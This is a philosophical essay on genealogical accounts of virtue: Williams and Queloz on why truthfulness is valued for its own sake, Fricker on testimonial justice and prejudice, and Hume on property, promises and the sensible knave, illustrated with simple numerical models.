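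Williams thinks they can generally get this assurance only if each of them is disposed to be trustworthy and they all know it. One important way to secure such a disposition is for people to think of keeping faith with others as good in itself. Similarly, he suggests that the search for truth has been so useful largely because the people who insisted on having true beliefs were "bloody-minded rather than benefit-minded". They wanted to know what was true whether or not it would help them.

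Noticing that honesty works better when people value it for its own sake would not be enough to make them honest. The hunter could accept this and still have no reason to tell the truth today, when a lie is worth 3 to him. Williams finds this flaw in David Gauthier's theory that purely self-interested people would become reliable cooperators because they would see the advantages of doing so. Gauthier's critics answered that each person would still have reason to fear that the others would cheat, and so would cheat first.

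Williams argues that indirect utilitarianism has the same trouble. Utilitarians judge everything by how much it adds to well-being, and indirect utilitarians also hold that people often do better by following rules or cultivating habits than by calculating each time. But if an honest habit is valuable only because it adds to well-being, someone who sees that a lie would add more today has no reason not to lie, so the habit will not survive reflection.

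### What makes the value intrinsic

To avoid this result, Williams must explain how people can value honesty for its own sake without pretending. He offers two conditions that are together enough for something to be an intrinsic good. First, people must need, or very nearly need, to treat it as good in itself to meet their basic needs. Second, they must be able to do so coherently. They must be able to make sense of the value from the inside, by relating it to their feelings and to other things they value, and they must still value it when they think about where it came from.

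This differs from the view that there is nothing more to say about an intrinsic good. Queloz (2018) points out in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* that G. E. Moore tested for intrinsic goods by asking whether something would still be good if it existed by itself. Williams thinks almost the opposite, that a person to whom nothing else mattered could not make sense of honesty as good in itself, because she would have nothing to relate it to.

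Ancient Greeks could relate truthfulness to honour and shame, while people today are more likely to say that a liar manipulates his victim. Williams describes how someone feels when she finds out that a person she believed was lying. She thought she was learning how things were, but she was learning only what the liar wanted her to think. She resents the power he had over her as well as her own mistake. Someone who sees lying this way has a reason not to lie, whether or not she would be caught.

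### Functions that efface themselves

Queloz uses Williams's account to define a more general pattern, which he calls self-effacing functionality. A practice has a self-effacing function if it is useful only because people do not engage in it for the sake of its usefulness. He sets out four conditions:

- The practice makes a useful difference to people's lives.
- People have motives for engaging in it that do not depend on its being useful in the case at hand.
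- It would be unstable or ineffective without such motives.
- People have these motives because the practice would not work without them.

The last two conditions exclude many things that people do for their own sake. For example, we eat sweet fruit because we like it, but the practice does not depend on the liking, since we could go on eating it for our health. Truthfulness is different, if Williams is right, because the hunter who tells the truth only for its benefits will stop whenever detection is unlikely. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Queloz quotes, thinks that ethical norms often have this structure, and mentions promise-keeping, property rights and the rule of law.

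Queloz uses "de-instrumentalization" for the process by which a practice or concept outgrows the purposes that first gave people a reason for it. He also finds it in Hume's account of justice and Craig's account of knowledge. An individual could not de-instrumentalize truthfulness by working out what would serve her purposes, because the resulting reason to be truthful does not refer to those purposes. This requires a community whose members praise and reward people for contributing well to the pool of information and shame them for contributing badly.

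Someone who learns that honesty serves this function can still value it for its own sake, just as someone can learn that friendship is good for her health without giving up her friends.

### What the model leaves to history

Williams thinks an invented story can show that every society needs some form of Accuracy and Sincerity, and that its members must value them for more than their usefulness. But the story can't show which other values will support them. Honour supported them in one place and freedom from manipulation in another, and only history can explain the difference.

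History also extends the virtues to new subjects. People who pool information have to be truthful about recent events, such as a flood this morning or a bear seen last week. They need not think that every real event took place a definite number of years ago, or that a story about a king who lived long ago must be either true or false. Williams argues that the Greek historian Thucydides changed this in the fifth century BC by treating stories about the remote past as seriously as people already treated reports of recent events.

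A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the earlier historian Herodotus already dated events, put them in order and tried to explain them. If so, the new attitude may have come from a wider cultural change rather than from one man. This would do little harm to the genealogy, because Williams needs to claim only that the attitude had a beginning and that the need to pool information did not produce it.

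Some later changes have even less to do with that need. In the eighteenth century, Jean-Jacques Rousseau came to think that being truthful meant revealing oneself completely, as he tried to do in his *Confessions*. This assumes that people can see what is in their own minds and need only be frank about it. But his friend Denis Diderot thought that a person finds in herself a changing mixture of wishes, fears and images, and has to make a settled self out of them before she can be true to it. Williams sides with Diderot. Nobody who knew only that people need to share information could have predicted that Sincerity would turn into this ideal of personal authenticity.

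Rorty, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 2002, admired these historical chapters but could not see how they continued the earlier argument. A reviewer in Times Higher Education also found it unclear how the chapters were supposed to show the deniers that they were wrong. Queloz answers that the history brings in the local needs that the simple model leaves out. The history also bears on the deniers because if people once began to care about the truth in some area, such as the distant past, they could stop caring about it. In such areas the need to pool information gives them little reason to prefer truth to myth, so Williams has to appeal to more local concerns, including those of liberal societies.

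### Whether usefulness can support an intrinsic value

McGinn objects that Williams cannot show that truthfulness is more than useful, because explaining what a virtue does for people shows only why it is useful. McGinn adds that we can also explain how vices such as stealing come about without justifying them. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees with McGinn and points out that deception can be useful too, as when a doctor lies to a dying child.

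Queloz replies that Williams is not trying to give truthfulness an intrinsic value. People already value it for its own sake, and Williams asks whether they are right to. He answers that they need to value it this way and can make sense of doing so, and he thinks there is nothing more to being an intrinsic good. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts that last claim. Someone who shares Moore's idea of intrinsic value will say that Williams has explained why people *regard* honesty as good in itself but has left open whether it is.

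McGinn also suspects Williams of being a utilitarian in disguise. If truthfulness is good because it makes people better off, Williams should say so, and his own objection to indirect utilitarianism would then apply to him. Queloz answers that a utilitarian has to combine two incompatible thoughts, that truthfulness is valuable in itself and that it is valuable *only* as a means to well-being. Williams does not need the "only", because on his account people value honesty itself, and this attitude turns out to be useful. When the hunter asks why he should not lie, he can answer that it would be a shabby way to treat his friends. The usefulness of his attitude helps explain why he has it, but he does not need that usefulness to justify telling the truth.

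McGinn's last challenge is that the story about a state of nature is superfluous, because the benefits of truthfulness could explain just as much without it. This underrates the story in one respect, since a list of benefits would not show that people lose them if they are honest only for the sake of the benefits. To see this, we have to imagine a community whose members have no other motive and work out what happens to it. But McGinn is right that this argument does not have to be a narrative. One could compare a community that values honesty for its own sake with one that doesn't. Queloz might not mind, since he too thinks of the state of nature as a model. He would add that real practices of truthfulness contain much that no function explains, so a purely functional account of them would be false.

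Rorty asks how anyone could tell that a person treats something as an intrinsic good. He says that people asked why honesty is good will mention other good things, and may well say, "Think what would happen if everybody lied!" He cannot see what behaviour would show that these are not their real reasons. On Williams's account, though, people should be expected to mention other values, because that is how they make sense of the value of honesty. The hunter's case also suggests a test. Someone who values honesty only for its benefits to himself will lie when the chance of detection is well below 25 per cent, and someone who values it for its own sake often will not. In a similar example from McGinn, an acquaintance asks whether you have seen the $100 bill he left lying about, and you notice it under a plate. You could keep it by telling a quick lie, but you blurt out where it is. Such a test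 cannot distinguish valuing honesty from a mere habit of honesty, but it does distinguish both from calculation.

According to Queloz, Nagel is puzzled by the idea of vindicating a value through a genealogy. Queloz responds by asking whom the vindication is for. A determined liar can accept every step of Williams's argument, including the claim that communities need honest people, and go on lying. Williams is addressing people who already care about honesty and wonder whether they are being naive. They learn that their attitude meets a basic need and that they can keep it without deceiving themselves. This seems the right way to understand the argument, but it leaves open what the community should do about its liars.

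### Whether incentives could do the same work

A community might deal with its liars by making sure that honesty is in people's interest. Williams agrees that it often is, and mentions Adam Smith's baker, who can be trusted because he wants his customers to come back. This works only if the baker and the customer will meet again and the customer will recognise him.

Repeated dealing could explain why the hunter stands to lose 20. Suppose he expects ten more exchanges with the others, each worth 2 to him, and they will end all of them if they catch him lying. If he expects only two more, he stands to lose 4, and the lie is worth telling even if they are certain to find out. If both sides also know which exchange will be the last, nothing deters a lie in it. Knowing this, they have no future cooperation to protect in the exchange before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange.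 Game theorists have shown that purely self-interested players can keep cooperating when they do not know which exchange will be the last, if they care enough about the future and are good enough at detecting cheats.

Reputation makes the penalty larger. If five other groups would also stop dealing with the hunter, and he expects ten exchanges worth 2 with each of them, he stands to lose 120 instead of 20. He then has reason to lie only if the chance of detection is below about 4 per cent. However, the other groups have to hear about the lie from somebody, and a rival could invent one. A system of reputation is itself a pool of information that depends on people being truthful about one another, so it can strengthen existing honesty but cannot easily create it.

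Economists and biologists who study signalling ask when a signal is worth believing even though the sender might gain by deceiving. One answer is that sending it should be worse for a liar than for an honest sender. "The valley is empty" is equally easy to say whether or not it is true. But the hunter could leave his best spear with the others and forfeit it if they ever find deer there. If this were the only penalty for lying and there were a 10 per cent chance that somebody would check, the spear would have to be worth more than 50 to him for the expected loss to outweigh the 5 he gains.

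The others could also verify reports at random. If they checked slightly more than one in four and every check exposed a lie, the original penalty of 20 would be enough to keep the hunter honest. If each trip to the valley lowered their payoff by 4, checking would lower it by only a little over 1 per report on average. That may well be less of a burden than bringing up every child to care about honesty. But the deer may have moved on by the time anyone gets there, and nobody can go back to check what a witness saw yesterday. Incentives are therefore weakest where an inquirer depends most on her informant.

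Queloz concedes that a society that systematically rewarded truthfulness could in principle get by without people valuing it for its own sake, because the rewards would serve the same function. The third of his four conditions therefore holds only in certain circumstances. Where people can check most reports and expect to keep dealing with each other, self-interest can be enough to keep them honest, and the function of honesty is not self-effacing. Williams's argument applies to the many cases in which nobody would ever discover a lie, and he claims only that people need, "or nearly" need, to value truthfulness for its own sake.

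### Which agents have a use for Sincerity

The hunter's problem depends on three facts about him and his neighbours. First, he has private information. If they had all seen the deer, he could not have fooled them.

Their interests also conflict, but only in part. If the community divided every catch equally, no matter who found it, he would gain nothing by hiding the herd. If they were enemies who could gain only at each other's expense, nobody would believe what he told them about the valley, and there would be no pool of information for him to exploit.

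Finally, they do not always detect lies. If they did, he would lose 20 every time he lied to gain 5, and would not need to value honesty for its own sake to stay truthful.

None of this is unique to human beings, but Williams's solution requires more of the agents than the problem does. They must be able to care about something for its own sake and to connect it with other things they care about, such as their honour or their friends. He stresses that they are people with desires and temptations, not devices whose behaviour others can predict. A device that always reported what it detected would be useful to the pool of information, but it would have no temptation to resist and so no need for a virtue of Sincerity.

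## Testimonial justice: Fricker on prejudice in deciding whom to believe

An informant can be accurate and honest and still add nothing to what her community knows, because nobody believes her. Craig and Williams say much about informants but little about the people who listen to them. In *Epistemic Injustice*, Miranda Fricker (2007) argues that people who pool information also need good recipients of it, and that being a good recipient takes a distinct virtue, which she calls testimonial justice.

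A recipient is not always an inquirer in Craig's sense. As Queloz points out, people pick up much more information than they set out to find. A woman mending a net can learn from a passer-by that the river is rising without having wondered about it, provided she is willing to take his word.

### Credibility and prejudice

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of the book, Fricker starts by noting that a hearer has to judge, usually without much thought, how far to believe a speaker. She should believe him as far as the evidence suggests that he is telling the truth. If she believes him less than that, he has a credibility deficit, and if prejudice causes the deficit, he suffers a testimonial injustice.

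For Fricker, giving a speaker too little credibility is a testimonial injustice only if prejudice causes it. She imagines an ethicist who looks up a man she has met, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a doctor. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department, so when he criticises a theory in her field, she gives his opinion less weight than it deserves. Fricker thinks this is an unlucky mistake and does him no injustice. She would say the same if the woman had been careless in looking him up, since even a stupid mistake is not an insult.

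Fricker is most interested in prejudice about social identity, such as race, sex or class, because it affects people in many parts of their lives. She calls the resulting injustice systematic. By contrast, referees of a scientific journal may be prejudiced against a research method and ruin the careers of people who use it, but this prejudice will not affect whether a court believes those people.

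Hearers can also believe a speaker too much. Fricker does not usually count this as an injustice, because it tends to benefit the speaker and does not insult him. She makes an exception for someone whom people flatter all his life until he becomes too arrogant to learn anything. Queloz thinks excess credibility is a bigger problem than she allows, because gullible hearers let falsehoods into the pool of information, and people who defer to supposed experts give up some of their freedom for nothing.

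### The trial of Tom Robinson

Fricker takes her main example from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young black man, is on trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. Her injuries show that whoever beat her led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since he was a boy. In fact, she tried to kiss him and he ran away, but the all-white jury convicts him.

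The prosecutor asks Robinson why he so often did odd jobs for her without pay, and he answers truthfully that he felt sorry for her. To the white jurors, a black man who pities a white girl is claiming to be better off than she is, and they lose whatever trust they had in him. They also take his running away as a sign of guilt, though he would have looked just as guilty if he had stayed. The jurors' prejudice leads them to treat the signs of a good informant, such as his honest answer, as reasons to distrust him.

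Fricker thinks the jurors really believe Robinson is guilty, so they go wrong in judging his testimony. If they had privately thought him innocent, they would have judged his testimony correctly and then acted wrongly by convicting him. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, tells them to do their duty and then seems to add, under his breath, "In the name of God, believe him."

### Adding groups to the state of nature

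Fricker asks whether the virtue that these jurors lacked meets a need of every human society, or only of societies with a history like theirs. To find out, she returns to the simple community of Craig and Williams and makes one change. Its members now belong to rival groups, feel loyal to their own, and tend to see outsiders as ignorant or out to trick them.

Queloz describes Fricker as removing only as much idealization from her model as necessary. She has to add groups, because the problem of prejudice in deciding whom to believe does not arise without them. If she also added segregation and jury trials, the model would be more realistic, but it would show only that people in those circumstances need testimonial justice. She also has to describe the problem without assuming the value she is defending. She can do this because everyone has an interest in finding out the truth, even people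 who see nothing wrong with prejudice.

Suppose the shepherd at the ford is one of the hill people, and Ben comes from the valley, where everyone thinks the hill people are fools. The shepherd is right 92 per cent of the time, and Ben, with his cart of grain, needs 90 per cent reliability before he will cross. If prejudice makes Ben put the shepherd's reliability at 72 per cent, he will not cross. Taking off only 3 points would have the same effect. This fits Fricker's view that prejudice often lowers a speaker's credibility somewhat, sometimes to below the threshold for belief, but seldom makes people reject something obvious.

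The whole community loses information this way. If ten people each watch a different place, five from the hills and five from the valley, and neither group believes the other, each person learns about only five places instead of ten.

### A virtue that corrects for prejudice

Fricker's remedy is the virtue of testimonial justice, which she adds to Williams's Accuracy and Sincerity as a third basic virtue of truth. Someone who has it may notice that prejudice is affecting her judgement and correct for it by reminding herself that an outsider is not necessarily a liar. With enough training, she may judge speakers fairly from the start.

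In a later paper, *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker explains why people have to correct for prejudice rather than hope to be free of it. Stereotypes are so widespread that they influence even people who reject them. Someone on an appointments panel may have no negative beliefs about older workers and still find the younger applicant more promising.

Queloz mentions that one could treat testimonial justice as part of Accuracy, since both involve taking trouble to get things right. But the trouble is unusual here, because Ben would have to check how he listens rather than check the world, as a lookout does by going closer to a brown shape.

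Queloz argues that if Ben corrected for his prejudices purely for his own benefit, he would do so only when he expected to learn something useful. Ben can be selective in this way, even though a person who realises that he is prejudiced has already begun to doubt his judgement, because he can choose whether to look for prejudice in the first place. He may not bother when the speaker seems to have nothing to offer him. So testimonial justice, like Sincerity, seems to work best in people who value it for its own sake.

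But correcting for prejudice against speakers may not be enough. *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It* (Lowe 2024) argues that hearers are often prejudiced against what a speaker says. If the valley people cannot bear to think that the hill people's ford is safer than their own bridge, they will dismiss anyone who tells them so, even a neighbour.

### Why people lack a virtue they need

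Whereas Craig explains why people everywhere have a certain concept, Fricker starts from a virtue that she thinks people mostly lack, and her genealogy is meant to show that they should acquire it. But if people need testimonial justice so much, one would expect them to have developed it. Queloz illustrates this difficulty with Émile Faguet's remark about Rousseau's claim that man is born free and is everywhere in chains. Faguet thought it would be just as reasonable to say that sheep are born carnivorous and everywhere eat grass.

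Fricker therefore needs a theory of error that explains why the need did not produce the virtue. Queloz finds the basis for one in her book. Hearers seldom know much about an individual speaker, so they have to rely on generalisations about kinds of people, and they easily mistake a prejudice for a reliable generalisation. Prejudices also work unnoticed, change form over time, and have more to sustain them in a large, complex society than in the state of nature.

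People may also lack the ideas they would need to recognise a prejudice. In the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, which is set in the 1950s, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Tom Ripley of murdering her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion as "female intuition". He has good reason to want the truth about his son, but his prejudice keeps him from it. To correct for that prejudice reliably, he would need a critical understanding of how men and women treat each other. Fricker blames people for such failures only if that understanding is available in their society.

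The ford example suggests a further explanation. Because Ben does not cross, he never finds out that the shepherd was right. Mistaken distrust may go unnoticed in this way, whereas someone who trusts a bad informant soon discovers the error by acting on it. Experience therefore corrects too much trust better than too little, and a community can miss truths because of prejudice for a long time without noticing.

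A theory of error also makes Fricker's claim harder to test, because once she has explained why the virtue is rare, its rarity no longer counts against the claim that people need it. The claim then depends on whether prejudice would cause such a community to miss many truths, and whether correcting for prejudice would recover them.

### Whether losing truths is what wrongs the speaker

On 22 April 1993, a gang of white teenagers in London fatally stabbed Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager. His friend Duwayne Brooks, who is also black, was the chief witness. According to the inquiry led by Sir William Macpherson, the only senior officer there before the ambulance came did not try to find out from Brooks what had happened. Nobody suggested using him in the search for the attackers, although he knew where they had last been. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker argues that racial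 stereotypes led the police to see him as part of the trouble. The police lost evidence they needed. She thinks they also committed a separate wrong by insulting him as someone capable of knowing things, and so as a rational being.

Some of her other examples support this separation. A flight attendant pays little attention to a bossy passenger's instructions about a sick man because he does not realise that she is a nurse. Useful information goes to waste, but he has not wronged her. The reverse can also happen. Anna, who only wants to pick plums, requires just 70 per cent. If she shares Ben's prejudice and puts the shepherd at 72 per cent, she will still take his advice and lose nothing, but she thinks less of him for the same bad reason as Ben.

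Prejudice can also wrong one group while depriving another of knowledge. If only the valley people are prejudiced, they learn about five of the ten places, while the hill people, whom they wrong, listen to everyone and learn about all ten. Luzzi goes further and describes a testimonial injustice with no credibility deficit, in which opposing prejudices leave the speaker with exactly the credibility she is due.

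Fricker explains the wrong using Craig's distinction between informants and sources of information. Craig ties the concept of knowledge to informants only. A barometer is a source of information, and people can be sources too. In *Group Testimony?*, Fricker imagines a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose. She can tell from his nose that it was sunny, and she could also learn this by overhearing him complain to someone else that he forgot his sun cream. He becomes her informant only when he tells her in answer to her need to know. Craig thought such situations have a "special flavour" because the people in them treat each other as "subjects with a common purpose".

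Fricker thinks this flavour comes from trust, and she illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Annette Baier. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have inconvenienced them, but they could not have accused him of letting them down. If a neighbour had asked him the time and he had lied, the neighbour could have resented it.

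A prejudiced hearer may treat a speaker as a mere source of information when she is trying to be an informant. The police misread Brooks's agitation as a sign of hostility when they should have been listening to what he told them.

*Varieties of testimonial injustice* asks what testimony adds to the wrong, since Greenleaf's remark to Marge would be disrespectful anyway. Fricker answers that in Craig's story people first count as knowers by being informants, so a hearer who excludes someone from that role implies that she is not fully a knower. Queloz thinks this claims too much, because Craig's own story loosens the connection between knowing and telling. Telling may therefore be less central to knowledge now than it was at the start.

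Other philosophers explain the wrong without a genealogy. Crawford, in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, holds that the prejudiced hearer wrongs the speaker because he cannot justify his response to her. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) treats beliefs, like actions, as ways of relating to other people, so that a hearer can wrong a speaker by what he believes. Either account fits the shepherd's complaint against Anna better than an appeal to lost truths does. The genealogy adds a reason to correct for prejudice that even people who care nothing for the speaker can accept, though Queloz doubts that it would reform many of them.

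### Whether every community needs it

In Craig's model, people need informants as soon as they have separate information and depend on each other for it. They need testimonial justice only if they also belong to groups and misjudge each other because of their group membership. So Fricker's need is less generic than Craig's, although it may still be universal among human beings, since it is hard to imagine a human society that does not distinguish insiders from outsiders, or young from old. The prejudices that members of a society have to correct for will depend on its history.

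Part of the problem arises even without groups, because Craig's inquirers already rely on generalisations about who is likely to be right, and these can be wrong. But if inquirers gave up a generalisation whenever the evidence went against it, Accuracy would be enough. They need a further virtue only if something, such as loyalty to their own side, keeps them from giving it up.

Distrust of outsiders is not always prejudice. If rivals lie about hunting grounds three times in ten and friends one time in ten, a hearer who believes both equally misjudges at least one of them. Testimonial justice requires her to believe each speaker as far as the evidence supports, which may mean believing a rival less than a friend.

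### Agents who could do without the virtue

Agents would have little use for stereotypes if each knew how often every other agent had been right. People in a small community may come close to knowing this after dealing with each other for years. Fricker notes that a speaker's accent affects his credibility most when he and the hearer meet only once. Agents who had to judge many strangers quickly would need a shortcut, and could then make the same mistake as the valley people.

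A hearer without human feelings or loyalties could still pick up a false generalisation from misleading evidence and miss truths just as Ben does, though she should be easier to correct. But she would commit a testimonial injustice only if the speaker were someone who can have a claim to being believed and who is wronged by being dismissed out of prejudice. A barometer does not meet this condition, so people who ignore an accurate one lose information without wronging it.

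## Property and promises: Hume on rules that remedy conflict

People who live together have to deal with errors and lies, but they also come into conflict over goods. Someone who gives her neighbour corn no longer has it, whereas she still knows whatever she tells him. In the third volume of the *Treatise*, Hume explains how people could settle such conflicts and derives two obligations, to respect other people's property and to keep promises. Queloz thinks this account has as good a claim as any to be the first complete genealogy of its kind.

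Hume uses "justice" mainly to mean respecting property. An honest man may say that he repays a loan because he ought to, but Hume denies that this could have been anyone's original motive. He thinks an action is virtuous only because of the motive behind it, so some other motive must have made repaying loans virtuous before anyone could repay one out of duty. According to Queloz, Hume finds no natural motive that could have done this. Self-interest, left to itself, tempts people to take things, and kindness to strangers is too weak to stop them.

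### Why people leave each other's goods alone

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume distinguishes three kinds of goods. Our mental satisfactions are safe from other people. An attacker can injure someone's body but does not gain the health his victim loses. Possessions cause conflict because a sack of corn is as useful to a thief as to the farmer who grew it, and there is not enough corn for everybody.

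Hume thinks that most people's kind feelings, taken together, outweigh their selfish ones, and points out that heads of families usually spend most of their money on their wives and children. But generosity limited to one's family can be as disruptive as selfishness, since a man may steal his neighbour's corn to feed his children.

The remedy is a convention of leaving everyone in possession of what they have. It is in my interest to leave your corn alone provided that you leave mine alone, and you have the same interest. Queloz adds that each of us must know that the other sees this, and that the other knows we both see it, because only then can we count on each other. Hume compares us to two men who row a boat together without having promised to. The convention cannot depend on a promise, because Hume explains promises by conventions too.

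So self-interest itself leads people to hold back, once they see that they will end up with more that way. Seeing this takes little foresight, because they grow up in families where parents have to stop their children from fighting over things, so they already know something of what such a rule can do.

People have the concept of property only from this point on. For Hume, owning something means possessing it under rules that the community follows, so nobody could have introduced the rules to protect property that already existed.

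The benefits come from the whole system of rules, and a single just act may do harm. If a man returns a fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot", the public may be worse off. Hume elsewhere compares such acts to the stones in a vault, each of which would fall if the others did not hold it up. So someone who considers only the effects of one act will sometimes have a reason to break the rules.

### Many rules would do

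People who agree that possession should be stable still have to settle who possesses what. Suppose a meadow is worth 6 to each of two herders, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it. They can avoid the fight by letting the first to arrive have the meadow, or by letting the one who lives nearer have it. But if one herder follows the first rule and the other follows the second, they may both claim it.

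In *Of the rules, which determine property*, Hume rejects the rule that each thing should go to the person who can make the best use of it. People would quarrel about who that was, and they adopted the convention of property to end quarrels. He thinks the founders of a society would let everyone keep what they already had, because people are most attached to what they are used to. Later they would need other rules, for example that whoever first takes possession of a thing owns it, that long possession gives a title, that the owner of a garden owns its fruit, and that children inherit from their parents.

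Hume allows that reasons of public interest support most of these rules, but suspects that their content depends mainly on the imagination. He imagines a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrelling over a bottle of Rhenish, a bottle of Burgundy and a bottle of port. An umpire would naturally give each man the wine of his own country, with the port going to the Spaniard.

Sometimes the imagination gives no clear answer. In a story Hume found in many writers on law, two Greek colonies each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. One messenger saw that he was losing the race, so he threw his spear and hit the gate before the other arrived. Hume thinks it is impossible to decide which colony owned the city.

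Hume returned to the subject in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where the section "Of Justice" compares systems of property to houses. All birds of one species build the same nest, but people build different houses in different times and places, though always with walls and a roof. Likewise, people in a dry country with plenty of land may own wells but not fields. So the need for some rule of property is far more general than the need for any particular rule.

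The choice of rule still matters to the people who live under it, because letting everyone keep what they have suits those who start with the most. Hume lists the work of slaves, along with the fruit of a garden and the young of cattle, among the things that people count as the owner's property. A need to avoid quarrels might explain why slave-owners respected each other's claims, but it gives the slaves no reason to respect them.

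### The two farmers

In *Of the transference of property by consent*, Hume notes that rules for assigning property depend heavily on chance, so many people end up with things that do not suit them. Trading helps when they have the goods with them, but a person cannot hand over a house twenty leagues away or a day's work he will do tomorrow.

In *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume describes two farmers who have no affection for each other. Call them Adam, whose corn is ripe today, and Ruth, whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmer brings in 10 sacks with help and 4 alone, and that a day spent helping is as bad for the helper as losing 2 sacks.

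| | Adam | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Both help | 8 | 8 |
| Ruth helps, Adam does not | 10 | 2 |
| Neither helps | 4 | 4 |

Ruth decides first. If she helps Adam today, he will have his 10 sacks by tonight, and helping her tomorrow would only bring him down to 8. So he will stay at home, leaving her with 2. Ruth expects this and does not help him, so they get 4 sacks each instead of 8. Hume thinks gratitude is unreliable in such cases, especially when Adam knows that Ruth helped him only for her own benefit.

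Hume does not expect moralists to make the farmers kinder, but he thinks that they can learn to pursue their interests less directly. If they expect to be neighbours for years, Adam has a reason to return Ruth's help. He would save 2 by staying at home, but he would lose 4 in every later year in which she refused to work with him. (As with Williams's hunter, this reasoning breaks down if they both know which harvest will be the last.)

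This much is possible without promises. But people also do favours for their friends and expect nothing in return, so Adam could say he took Ruth's help as a favour. Hume thinks people invented a form of words to distinguish deals from favours. When Adam says "I promise", he expresses his resolution to help and accepts that nobody will trust him again if he doesn't. If the other farmers would also refuse to deal with him, he has more to lose than Ruth's help. His promise gives him a new reason to turn up tomorrow, and Ruth can rely on it. Adam could also leave his ox with her overnight, as the hunter could leave his spear, which would be a functional equivalent of the promise.

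Hume argues that no mental act could make a promise binding without a convention of promising. Resolving to do something does not bind a person to do it, and people can promise what they have no wish to do, so the act is neither a resolution nor a desire. Nor can it be willing the promised action, since that action lies in the future and Hume thinks the will affects only present actions. The person would have to will the obligation itself, which Hume thinks is absurd because obligations depend on feelings that nobody can change at will. Philosophers who reject this view of obligation need not accept the argument.

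The rules about which promises are binding give Hume better evidence. A man who secretly intends to break his promise is still bound by it, but one who is obviously joking is not. A badly wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon must pay, but a man who promises money to a robber owes nothing, although both promise out of fear. This makes sense if promises exist for the public's convenience, since people want surgeons to treat patients who will pay later and do not want robbers to collect on promises made under threat.

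### How people come to approve of justice itself

In a small community, self-interest is enough to keep people just, because anyone can see the harm that breaking the rules does. In a large society this harm is harder to see, and people often prefer a smaller gain they can have now. But they still notice when someone else's injustice harms them. Even injustice that does not affect them displeases them, because they share the victim's distress through what Hume calls sympathy. He thinks this displeasure leads people to call injustice a vice.

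They then judge themselves in the same way, partly because they sympathise with what others feel about them. Queloz quotes Hume's example of a man who is mortified to hear that he has bad breath, although the smell does not bother him.

Hume admits that sympathy alone is too weak to control people's passions and make them just. Parents also teach their children to think of honesty as honourable, politicians praise it, and people worry about their reputations. He denies that politicians could have invented morality on their own, because words like "honourable" would mean nothing to people who did not already have moral feelings.

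Adam Smith complained that Hume's appeal to usefulness makes approving of a person too much like approving of a chest of drawers. Queloz answers that Hume uses usefulness to explain why the practice arose, while people who have the moral feeling object to injustice in itself. Smith has a stronger case against the second *Enquiry*, where Hume calls usefulness the only source of our approval of justice. But even there, Hume allows that people often condemn injustice out of habit, without thinking about its consequences.

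### The sensible knave

Near the end of the second *Enquiry*, Hume considers a "sensible knave" who accepts that society could not survive without property. The knave usually follows the rules, but he breaks them when he can gain a lot without doing society much damage. For example, he might keep every promise to his neighbours but cheat a dying man whose will nobody else has read.

Hume concedes that it would be hard to find an answer the knave would accept. He replies that honest people find treachery too repugnant for any profit to outweigh it, and that they need a clear conscience to be happy. He adds that knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation often give in to a larger temptation, get caught and lose everyone's trust. Even those who succeed, he thinks, have given up their good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

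The warning about temptation doesn't apply to a knave with perfect self-control, and a knave without a conscience wouldn't care about keeping it clear. Queloz thinks Hume was right not to look for a proof that the knave is irrational. He cites Simon Blackburn, who says that what is wrong with the knave is simply that he is a knave. This seems right, but it makes Hume's account depend on such people being fairly rare. If too many people reasoned as the knave does, nobody could count on others to follow the rules, and the convention would collapse. A community therefore has good reason to raise its children to value justice for its own sake, as it does with truthfulness.

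### When justice would be useless

Hume tests his account by changing the circumstances and asking whether people would still need justice. Philosophers now use the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions that make justice both possible and necessary, an idea that influenced John Rawls. Charles Darwin and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later imagined creatures unlike us for similar purposes.

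Hume argues that nobody would claim property if nature gave everyone more than they could want, just as nobody claims to own the air. The same would be true if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves. Close families come near to this, and some religious enthusiasts tried to hold all their goods in common until their selfishness returned. At the other extreme, survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will keep them alive, because rules of property can no longer protect them. An honest man who ends up among ruffians may likewise take anyone's sword to defend himself.

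Abundance and benevolence might not remove the need for property as completely as Hume thinks. Even if paper were unlimited, a woman could still want the particular letters her mother wrote to her. Two doctors who cared equally about every patient could still disagree about who should get the last dose of a medicine, and would need a way to settle which of them decides. Rules about who controls what would still be useful to such people, even though they had little greed to restrain.

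### Creatures too weak to resist

Hume's most controversial case concerns rational creatures who live among us but are so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. He says we ought to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, connects this passage with a further condition for justice, a rough equality of power. According to *Hume on Resentment*, the creatures fall outside society because only the interests of rough equals help determine its conventions.

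Hume says this is our position towards animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards Indians, and abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment of them.

Many readers find Hume's conclusion morally unacceptable. If we took the creatures' fields and fed them well afterwards, he would have to say we had done them no injustice, yet people who cannot defend themselves seem to need rights more than anyone. Hume can reply that we would still have to be humane. But Michael Ridge, in a talk listed on the podcast site Hubhopper (2011), argues that Hume's best reply to the usual objections commits him to an odious paternalism. If the creatures had a claim to our kindness but no rights, we would have to do whatever we thought was good for them, even when they wanted something else.

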